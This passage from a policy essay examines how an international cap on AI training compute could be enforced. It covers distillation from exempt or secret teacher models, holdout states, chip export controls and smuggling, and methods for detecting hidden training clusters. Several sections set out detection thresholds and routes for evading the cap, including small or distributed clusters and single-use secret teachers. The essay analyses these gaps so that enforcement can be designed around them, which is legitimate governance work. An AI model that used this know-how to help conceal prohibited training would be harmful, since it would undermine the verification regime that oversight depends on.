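Safety research creates a conflict here, because other scientists can't check results they never see. Lifland and colleagues think a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from work on capabilities, since most projects contain some of both and the companies know more than the regulator. For national regulation, they propose setting aside some of a company's compute for safety work and publishing the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then have to share the gains with its competitors. The proposal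 would start with about 5 percent of compute and raise the share, perhaps to 25 percent, if this produced safety research without much progress in capabilities.

Under a cap, such publications could become training material. Researchers could publish their measurements and conclusions but keep the model's full answers at the site, where independent reviewers could check them. The proposal by Lifland and colleagues already lets auditors approve some omissions while keeping access to the complete records. Training methods need separate review, because a published method can help everyone train more capable models under the cap, even if the answers stay at the site.

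Inspectors need logs of the model's use to enforce these limits, but those logs are also a distillation dataset. They should stay at the site, under the same protection as the weights. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from removing data from a training facility, and a license could extend that rule to later use of the model. The license should also forbid the operator from training any other model on the logs without permission.

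For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft lets the technical body request copies of a model during and after training. Each copy needs as much security as the original. The draft also requires the body to give the United States and China all information it receives, but elsewhere it bars governments from accessing models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. These provisions conflict if "information" includes model files. A license should require copies to stay at the original site wherever possible and explicitly forbid the body from giving them to governments. When the license ends, the operator should seal or destroy every copy, including unfinished versions and stored answers.

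Inspectors must be independent of the people who benefit from the model. Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese inspectors who approve large permitted runs could also oversee exempt ones. Hausenloy and colleagues give more detail on how members would verify the ban on outside training than on how anyone would inspect the Consortium itself. Its members own the project and want its products, so a separate inspectorate should have the power to stop a release. Lifland and colleagues describe outside auditors with the same access as privileged employees, an arrangement that would suit both designs.

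If a general-purpose model exempt from the cap were allowed at a military site with lighter inspection, foreign inspectors would have the least access to what might be the strongest teacher in the world. Such models should therefore be allowed only at sites that accept full inspection.

Scher and colleagues compare their inspections with nuclear safeguards, under which countries without nuclear weapons may keep nuclear material if inspectors can confirm that its use is peaceful. The comparison works well for chips, which inspectors can count, but less well for a model's answers, which someone can copy without removing anything from the inventory. Inspectors would have to watch every route out of the site as well as check what remains inside.

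### Can an exempt project publish small models?

An international project will face pressure to give its members more than scientific papers. It could, for example, distill its best general model into an 8-billion-parameter model and publish the weights. Countries without large data centers could then run the small model themselves, and hospitals could use it without sending patient records abroad.

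Like the student in the earlier cost example, this model would comply with MIRI's cap if only its own training counted. But the published model would have some of the abilities that the cap was meant to contain, just as DeepSeek's distilled models had much of R1's skill in mathematics.

Users could then improve the published model or use it as a teacher. It might even teach small students better than the original would, by acting as a "teacher assistant" that bridges the capacity gap between them. If the project published a new student every year, publicly available models would improve as the licensed facility's models did, after a delay, regardless of the cap on ordinary training.

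The project could measure what a release would add by training a second student of the same size without the exempt teacher, using the best methods and data that ordinary developers may use, and testing both. If the student meant for release were no better on any important ability, releasing it would add nothing that ordinary developers couldn't already produce, though it could still help countries that lack the money or expertise to train such a model themselves. If it were better, the difference would come from the exemption, and release would make that advantage permanently available to everyone.

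A sensible license would therefore let the project publish general students only up to the level that permitted training can reach. That level should account for the pooling, long reasoning and repeated training that other developers may use. The project could make an exception for a student that exceeds this level in one approved field, such as reading medical scans, if its other abilities stay below the limit.

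If the teacher's compute counted toward the student's total, as Aguirre proposes, the small student model would need its own permission before release, which is the right time to check. Enforcement would be easier here than with anonymous distillers, because the project would have to declare which teacher it used.

Hausenloy and colleagues warn that sharing a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller opaque model could let others make existing large models much more capable. The Consortium would have to vet such techniques, and the same reasoning supports vetting a small model it wants to publish.

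Members could benefit in other ways. The project could publish the design of a medicine, for example, without the model that found it. It could also run a general model as a service for its members and could withdraw the service later, but distillers could collect the model's answers in the meantime.

### Is any exemption defensible?

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project at the present stage, and cite the Consortium as an example of one. International supervision wouldn't remove the danger of building a superintelligent system if nobody knows how to make it pursue human goals. Distillation strengthens their objection, because a project could keep perfect control of its own model and still pass dangerous abilities to outsiders through the model's answers.

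Their exemptions don't necessarily contradict this position, because a larger run for a protein or driving model may pose little of the general risk that the cap addresses. Scher and colleagues also name a globally monitored project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions, alongside years of demonstrated success in alignment research, which studies how to make AI pursue intended goals. They object to starting a general project before that research has succeeded.

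Supporters of an exempt project reply that a halt must keep its political support. Governments that expect never to benefit from advanced AI have a reason to leave the agreement or cheat. Hausenloy and colleagues regard membership in the project as an incentive, since countries that would otherwise lose the race could influence the project's direction and share in its results. The project's research might also help solve the safety problems that justify the cap, which could then end sooner.

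This argument depends on which countries belong to the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint megaproject. Such a project might reduce competition among the allies, but China would see its rivals' lead growing and have more reason to build its own.

It also depends on what the project shares. Access to the general model is the most obvious benefit for members, but it also exposes the model to distillers. Sharing only findings would contain the model better but give governments less reason to stay. MIRI's draft gives them another reason, since it allows only members to own large numbers of AI chips, which they can use to run existing models. That may be enough for countries that mainly want today's services, but probably not for those that fear falling behind in military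 or scientific power.

Narrow exemptions are easier to defend than general ones, if inspectors test for general abilities and judge the narrow ability safe to spread. A general exemption needs a closed site, members from both sides of the rivalry, and an agreement that members will receive findings but no access to the model. Governments should settle the question of access before training starts. Once the project has a valuable model, members who joined hoping to use it will press for access, and vetoing a release will be much harder.

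## What if some states stay outside the agreement?

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, even if its cap is meant to be universal. Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective, but their draft agreement would start with the United States and China and add other members over time. In the meantime, a developer in an outside state could lawfully train a model above the cap, and distillation could transfer that model's abilities to models in member states.

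Some states may never join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, an earlier version of MIRI's draft. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the treaty, and North Korea signed it but later left.

### Owners, renters and leavers

A state outside the agreement that has its own chips can train above-cap models without members' permission. If members refuse to sell it replacement chips and it can't make its own, it will gradually lose this capacity, because AI chips typically last only a few years. It will still be able to use the models it has already trained.

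A state outside the agreement that has no chips can rent computing power abroad. Inspectors monitor data centers in member states, and the training limits there apply to every customer, so an above-cap run would need chips in another non-member state. But member-state data centers may still run inference, so a customer could bring in a model trained elsewhere and use rented chips to generate distillation data from it.

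A member may also leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must help inspectors remove or disable its chipmaking equipment and all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. A government that leaves because it wants to train larger models has a reason to refuse. If it expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice, it could finish a very large run within a few months.

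Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and list some stronger ones. American and Chinese officials could install switches that could permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips could require regular approval from several members to keep running. Members could also put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The draft includes none of these, but it lets its Executive Council limit annual chip production. It also requires the Council's unanimous consent before one member sells chipmaking equipment to another, because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

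### How large a run could a small holdout manage?

The size of a training run is the number of chips × the speed of each chip × utilization × time. Suppose a state has 15,000 H100s. That is 0.1 percent of the world's stock at the start of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Each chip performs 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the state gets

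15,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 46 times MIRI's cap and a little more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The same cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in two days. The estimate is cautious, since it uses only two fifths of the speed per chip assumed in MIRI's draft.

The table shows what a 90-day run of each size would take under the same assumptions. The prices use the draft's 2025 figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s and leave out buildings, networking and power.

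| Size of run | H100s needed | Share of 15 million | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.002% | $10 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 0.02% | $100 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 0.2% | $1 billion |

The state would need to put the chips in one well-connected cluster and have people who know how to train large models. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier research. A state that copies published methods needs less expertise, but hiring could still be harder than buying 325 chips.

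### Which states have enough chips?

*The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, puts the US share of the computing power used for frontier AI at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent, the European Union's at under 5 percent and everyone else's at 5 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the roles of the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan as marginal.

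These shares show which states lead in compute, but even a state with a small share can exceed a fixed cap if it has enough chips. Four percent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 600,000, enough for 18 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. The United States and China could each exceed 10^26 alone. Several European and Asian states could probably exceed 10^25, and those with the most data centers could perhaps reach 10^26. A state with a single modest AI data center could exceed 10^24.

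A government doesn't necessarily control the chips on its territory. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and a government that hosts their data centers might have to seize the chips before using them for a national project. Any estimate of national capacity also goes out of date quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

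China is the most important possible holdout because it also makes AI chips. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China had access to 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power in April 2026, including rented chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, also from ChinaTalk, attributes only about 128,000 of these to a dedicated training cluster. At the rate used above, that cluster alone would reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. Data on China are incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

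China could also exceed the cap with domestic chips alone. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. But ChinaTalk expects Huawei to make 300,000 to 600,000 Ascend 910C chips this year.

Estimates of the 910C's performance vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found it performs 60 percent as well as an H100. ChinaTalk rates it slightly below Nvidia's H20 for training, which would make it less than a sixth as powerful as an H100. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 54,000 of these chips by the first estimate and over 200,000 by the second. Both numbers are below the low estimate of this year's output, though a 10^26 run might use most of it. Much of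 that output still depends on a stockpile of parts that TSMC made before export controls tightened.

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may soon provide better evidence. The company has been training it on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

A holdout that only slightly exceeds 10^24 FLOP would add little at first, because anyone can already download models trained with about five times that much compute. The more worrying runs start at around 10^25 FLOP. But a holdout that keeps improving its training methods can, like a licensed facility, produce better teachers each year with the same chips.

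### Keeping foreign teachers out

One state outside the agreement can supply above-cap models to the whole world, whereas a state that keeps its nuclear weapons doesn't thereby arm everyone else. If a company in the outside state publishes the weights of an above-cap model, people in every member state can use it as a teacher, and nobody can recall it. The company could also sell access to the model and let customers collect its answers for training. It doesn't need to be hostile to the agreement, since companies already do both for ordinary business reasons.

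Member states would therefore have to control which models enter as well as which ones their own developers train. They could block downloads, bar foreign AI services or punish people who use them.

Blocking downloads would be the least effective measure. Removing the files from websites and blocking foreign sources would stop casual users, but a determined user could encrypt the files, split them into parts or bring them across the border on a hard drive. A government would have to search people's private communications and luggage to catch this.

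Developers in the holdout state could also distill the teacher there and publish the student. An 8-billion-parameter student takes up about 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a filter that detects the teacher's file would not detect the student's.

Foreign services are easier to block, because a service needs a stable address and a way to collect payment. Network operators could block the address, and banks could refuse the payments. Some customers would still get through, as Chinese developers did to Claude even though Anthropic was trying to keep them out. A company in a holdout state might welcome such customers and help them disguise their traffic. One customer could then collect a dataset and share it with everyone else in the country.

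Penalties would work best against companies and universities that have something to lose. Inspectors could look for a forbidden teacher model's answers in the training data of monitored runs, and an organization caught using them could lose access to its chips. Miotti's ban on possessing and using above-cap systems would give governments a clear legal basis for these penalties.

A ban on all use of foreign models would also punish a student who asks a foreign chatbot for help with homework. A ban on training with a foreign model's answers would spare the student, but violations would be harder to prove, especially if the training took place on a small, unmonitored cluster. Import controls could keep large organizations compliant, but a small group that wanted a foreign teacher model could probably get one. Member states would do better to prevent the holdout from training the model.

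### Withholding chips and computing power

Under Article VI of MIRI's draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, but chip sales between members would be approved by default.

The supply chain makes a chip embargo more practical than most embargoes. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories in the world make all the main processors for AI chips, and inspectors could track everything that leaves them. But an embargo wouldn't affect chips that a holdout state already owns, and 3,250 of them are enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days.

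The draft lets non-members rent chips in member states under monitoring, but its commentary says members could also ban these rentals and cut off non-members' access to their AI models. A ban on renting would stop a holdout from using members' chips to run its own teachers. A ban on model access would make it harder for the holdout to distill the old closed models that members still operate. Both bans would also deprive the holdout's hospitals and businesses of useful services, which would give its government more reason to build a national AI industry.

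### What American export controls have achieved

The United States has tried for several years to keep its most powerful AI chips from China, but smugglers have undermined the controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

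Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that, as of November 2026, rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule also covers customers from other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Iran and Russia. To limit smuggling, the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer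 is based in the United States.

The limit suits a country that wants to slow a rival, but it is too high to enforce MIRI's cap because 760 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, by the estimate used earlier. The rule also doesn't currently cover data centers inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

Enforcement has been uneven. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The department added it to the Entity List on 23 November, after the story had become public. ChinaTalk doubts whether the department will enforce the new rule.

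If it does, the effect on China could be large. ChinaTalk expects the rule to add about six months to the American lead. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. It projects that strict enforcement, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would double the American advantage in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030 the advantage would be 17-fold if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5-fold if it grew quickly. Under a looser policy, the 2030 advantage would be 5-fold or 3-fold.

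Critics say the controls push China to replace foreign chips sooner. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who expect tighter controls to restrict access to advanced computing power, while demand for affordable AI speeds the move to domestic chips. Both effects could occur, with the restriction mattering more in the next few years and the domestic chips later. Hindustan Times says China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips.

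DeepSeek, Moonshot and others trained their above-cap open models while the controls were in force, and this is the evidence that matters most for a cap. The controls may have kept Chinese developers behind their American rivals, but they didn't keep Chinese training runs below 10^24 FLOP.

A coalition that included China could do better against smaller holdouts, because China is both the main destination for smuggled chips and the main alternative supplier. Most of the remaining states can't make advanced AI chips.

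### Sanctions and force

If denial fails, MIRI's draft calls for diplomacy, trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against members and non-members. These include sabotaging AI development with cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centers by military force.

The article requires credible evidence that someone is conducting, or is about to conduct, prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the threat has gone. Governments may not use it to annex territory or change a regime. They must publish their reasons and the conditions under which they will stop, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

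Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. Sanctions have a mixed record. The UN lifted most of its nuclear sanctions on Iran after Iran accepted limits in 2015, but sanctions on North Korea did not stop its weapons program.

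It is doubtful whether Article XII should apply to an ordinary above-cap teacher. The earlier version of the draft assumes that any unauthorized training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so it would technically cover a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. But it would be hard to call bombing a data center proportionate if the model being prevented were no better than those already available for download. The case for an attack becomes stronger as the teacher gets further ahead of permitted models, but the holdout also has more reason to defend it.

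Sanctions may also take months to have any effect, while the 15,000-chip cluster described above needs about 20 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Once the holdout has published a model's weights, destroying the data center only prevents later models. Members would have to act while the state was still assembling chips, when its intentions were less clear.

Using force against a holdout could also start a war, because only members promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression. The threat of an airstrike might not be credible against a nuclear-armed state.

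### Would a US-China coalition be enough?

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress every other potential developer if both governments were very worried about superintelligence. They expect most states to join once they understand the danger, with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure as incentives. They also warn that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would fail when the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

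The cap would fail if either the United States or China stayed out, because each has enough chips to train far above it. Rhodium Group describes a similar argument among American supporters of strict chip controls, who say the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

With both countries in the agreement, the remaining holdouts would depend mainly on the chips they already had. The estimate of a couple of years may still be too optimistic for distillation. A holdout's model would be a useful teacher once it surpassed what people can already download or train legally, even if it still trailed the best American models.

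The coalition would therefore need to know, before the cap took effect, which outside states had a few thousand connected chips. MIRI's draft encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member states but doesn't require it. Members could make an early offer to the states with that many chips. If those states accepted inspectors, they could keep using the chips to run existing models and would remain eligible to buy replacements. A country that mainly rents out its data centers would lose little by accepting, but if it refused, it would be left with chips that wear out within a few years.

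## Could a secret training run supply a teacher?

A government that has joined the agreement could still train above the cap in secret, or let a company do so. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects in member countries among the reasons their agreement might fail. They thought in 2025 that large secret government AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but might appear once governments recognized the strategic value of advanced AI.

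### A teacher that is used once

A secret model is normally of little benefit unless people use it, and every use could expose it. A company that served the model to millions of customers would need a large data center for as long as the service ran, and competitors would ask how the model got so good. With distillation, the developer can keep the secret model unreleased, run it once on a large batch of prompts, and present the student as an ordinary model trained within the cap.

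Suppose 1,000 H100s train a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, using 10^25 FLOP. At the rate in MIRI's draft, the training takes 117 days. Generating 10 billion tokens of answers, the amount in the earlier cost example, then takes about half an hour, or under six hours at a tenth of that rate. The authorities would have to notice the operation during the months of training, or learn of it later from people and records.

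Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at RAND, point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks of public AI products miss whatever a developer keeps private. If the teacher were kept secret, the public would see only the student. Whether tests on the student could reveal its teacher is a separate question.

Distillation makes a single undetected training run more valuable, because discovering the run late may not undo its effects. Inspectors who find a hidden stock of chemical weapons can have it destroyed. If they find a secret training cluster a year after the run, they can seize the chips, but several student models may already have been trained on the teacher's answers.

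Distillation mainly helps a secret developer who wants to sell the result or deploy it openly. That developer would have to explain the student's training data to inspectors if the student's training run exceeded 10^22 FLOP. A government that wants a model for military research can use the teacher in secret, so it doesn't need a student, which would have only part of the teacher's ability.

### How large the run has to be

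A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break MIRI's cap but gain the developer very little. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, permitted runs would match such a model in under eight months. Anyone can already download models trained with four to six times the cap without risking prosecution.

A secret teacher is worth the risk only if it beats both the permitted models and the open ones. A teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP would have ten times the compute of the largest permitted run but only about twice that of a typical strong open model. It would be modestly better than that open model, and perhaps no better than the newest ones, whose training compute is often undisclosed. A teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would have about 20 times the compute of a typical strong open model and a lead of roughly four years over permitted runs.

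A secret run therefore starts to matter at around 10^25 FLOP and becomes a serious problem at 10^26. These figures are for a cap of 10^24 FLOP that takes effect soon.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

The table gives the training time for clusters of different sizes at the rate in MIRI's draft. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgment of how hard a site of that size is to find.

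| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Easy |

At the slower rate used earlier for states outside the agreement, every run would take two and a half times as long. A real project would also need time for experiments. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas that work in small tests fail at larger scale, so researchers need bigger, more visible experiments to check them. A project that copied published methods could skip much of this work.

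A developer training for a year would need about 320 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP, or 3,200 to reach 10^26. But a longer run gives the authorities more time to find it, and permitted models keep improving in the meantime.

MIRI's timetable for registering existing clusters closely matches these training times. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest cluster in each group would have had only roughly enough time to reach 10^24 FLOP. Clusters below 100 chips are the exception. The treaty text gives members 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, but the team's more detailed plan allows two years for those below 100. In two years, a cluster of almost 100 chips could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the strong open models took.

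### Looking for buildings and power

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues expect a site of that size to have a large footprint, electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature, all visible from satellites or aircraft. Sites with hundreds of thousands of chips also need large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images.

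Inspectors can also use electricity records to find suspicious sites. They could visit every facility with unusually high consumption, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants, to check that nobody has turned it into a data center.

These methods quickly become less useful as clusters get smaller. A thousand H100s draw 0.7 megawatts, about as much as a large commercial building. The table gives ratings of how useful each method would be for checking another country's clusters, based on Scher and colleagues' judgment rather than tests.

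| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | High | High | Some | None | None |
| Power monitoring | High | High | None | None | None |
| Chip sales and supply records | High | High | High | High | High |
| Physical inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and human sources | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
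| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |

An image also can't show what a data center is computing. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images, and inspections that rely on them to choose targets, as a supplement to stronger methods, because a state with good security could keep a site from being recognized. A failed attempt to hide a site can still help investigators, since the extra construction involves more companies and workers who might talk.

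### Following the chips

Sales records can reveal small clusters because searching them doesn't depend on what a building looks like. Investigators would collect several years of records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers, then compare the purchases with declared clusters. Scher and colleagues expect even classified government projects to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

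The records show who bought a chip but not necessarily where it is now. Smuggled and resold chips are the largest gap in them. A year-long run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 330 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 have been smuggled into China. Investigators could watch smuggling networks and repair shops, which Scher and colleagues think would help even with small clusters. But investigators could not expect to account for every chip.

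Chips made after the agreement takes effect are easier to track, because only a few factories make them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry, identity checks on buyers and checks on a chip's location after its sale. Tracking should become more complete as the older, untracked chips wear out.

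### People who know about the run

A secret project also needs people. Baker and colleagues report that published contributor lists include 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the suppliers and technicians who would also notice an unusual project.

Whistleblowers can report a run at any stage, whatever the size of the cluster. MIRI's draft forbids retaliation against them and offers asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests also paying them rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial crime. The commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

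Interviews can also expose a project when the people interviewed don't intend to reveal it, because their accounts may contradict each other or the records. Interviews work less well against people who have agreed on a story. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments and recruit sources without the suspect government's cooperation. In nuclear verification, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But other governments may find such evidence hard to judge, because the agency that collected it will want to protect its sources.

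All these methods work less well against a small, loyal team. The head of Amazon's research laboratory for general AI estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Repeating published techniques at 10^25 FLOP takes less expertise than developing a frontier model, and AI systems are taking over more of the work. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how reliable these methods are, although the methods are the quickest to set up.

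The law itself would discourage most people. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it is of little use for judging projects that a government runs itself.

### Challenge inspections

Under MIRI's draft, any member may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours of approval. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country.

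An inspector inside a building can immediately tell whether it is a data center. Finding out what its chips did last month is harder, and depends on logs, stored models and the people who worked there. An inspection is therefore most useful during a training run.

A more serious weakness in the draft is that every member of the Executive Council must consent to an inspection. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. MIRI's draft could adopt the same rule, or take away a Council member's vote on inspections of its own sites.

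### Secret runs inside declared data centers

A secret run could also take place in a declared data center that is supposed to be serving existing models. MIRI's draft provides for inspectors and cameras at these sites, and for measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators must also declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors can rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match.

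Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | What it observes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The programs and data on each chip | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Measurements are imprecise |
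| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions and accidental disclosures | Participants may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Hard for other countries to check |

The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a violator who gets past one may still be caught by another. If three layers each had a one-in-three chance of detecting a run, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would detect it about 70 percent of the time. But the failures may be related, since a government that can keep its staff quiet is harder to catch through either interviews or whistleblowers.

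Measurement errors matter most at the largest sites. If sensors at a site with 100,000 chips could account for only 99 percent of the computing, the missing 1 percent would equal the output of 1,000 chips, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 117 days. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips suit rules that tolerate some undeclared use. MIRI's slow cables would be a separate safeguard.

The most ambitious layer, chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission, could disable a hidden cluster without anyone finding it. But researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable state. Until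 then, a cap would have to rely mainly on records, inspectors and whistleblowers.

The six layers also have a lower limit, because Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At MIRI's rate, 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 10^25 FLOP, so the proposal barely covers the smallest secret runs that matter, if it covers them at all.

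### Training spread over many small sites

The detection methods for buildings assume that the chips are in one place. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines distributed training, in which many small groups of chips in different places each process part of the data and exchange their results over the internet.

The original draft already prohibited this. It counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over a network. But owners didn't have to register a small group of chips on its own, and an inspector who found one might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger network. The draft assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow for practical training.

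To test that assumption, MIRI's researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator that predicts how well distributed training would work at larger scales. The results led the team to add a limit on memory. An owner must now register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the cluster is below the limit on computing speed.

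MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware. It also requires five times as many sites, because each can hold fewer chips. A wealthy government could afford double the cost. The number of sites is a bigger obstacle, since the network would need tens of thousands of them and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician could report the network, and an inspection of one site might lead to the others.

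MIRI concludes that such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That is plausible for a frontier-scale model, but the estimate extrapolates beyond any training run anyone has tried. A useful teacher can also be much smaller than a frontier model, and a smaller network with fewer sites and people would be harder to find. Chip tracking and whistleblower programs remain useful in either case because they don't depend on building size.

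### Which runs could the authorities find?

A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would probably be found if its developer wanted the result within a few months. Finishing in four months would take about 10,000 chips, and satellites and power records work well for detecting clusters of that size. Finishing in a year would take 3,200 chips, which is between the size that Scher and colleagues think could probably be found and the size for which they consider detection unclear.

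A run of 10^25 FLOP is much harder to rule out. It needs 1,000 chips for four months or 320 for a year, too few for power monitoring to help. Finding it would depend on an unexplained gap in the chip records or on someone disclosing the run. A run of this size is just large enough to produce a useful teacher for distillation, so compliance with a cap of 10^24 FLOP can't be fully verified at that scale.

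The problem gets worse if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues warn that at the historical rate of improvement, the cluster size that authorities must monitor shrinks by a factor of three each year. A teacher that takes a year to train on 320 chips today would need 107 chips after one year of progress, 36 after two and 12 after three, which is below the 16-chip limit. Scher considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable, since he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

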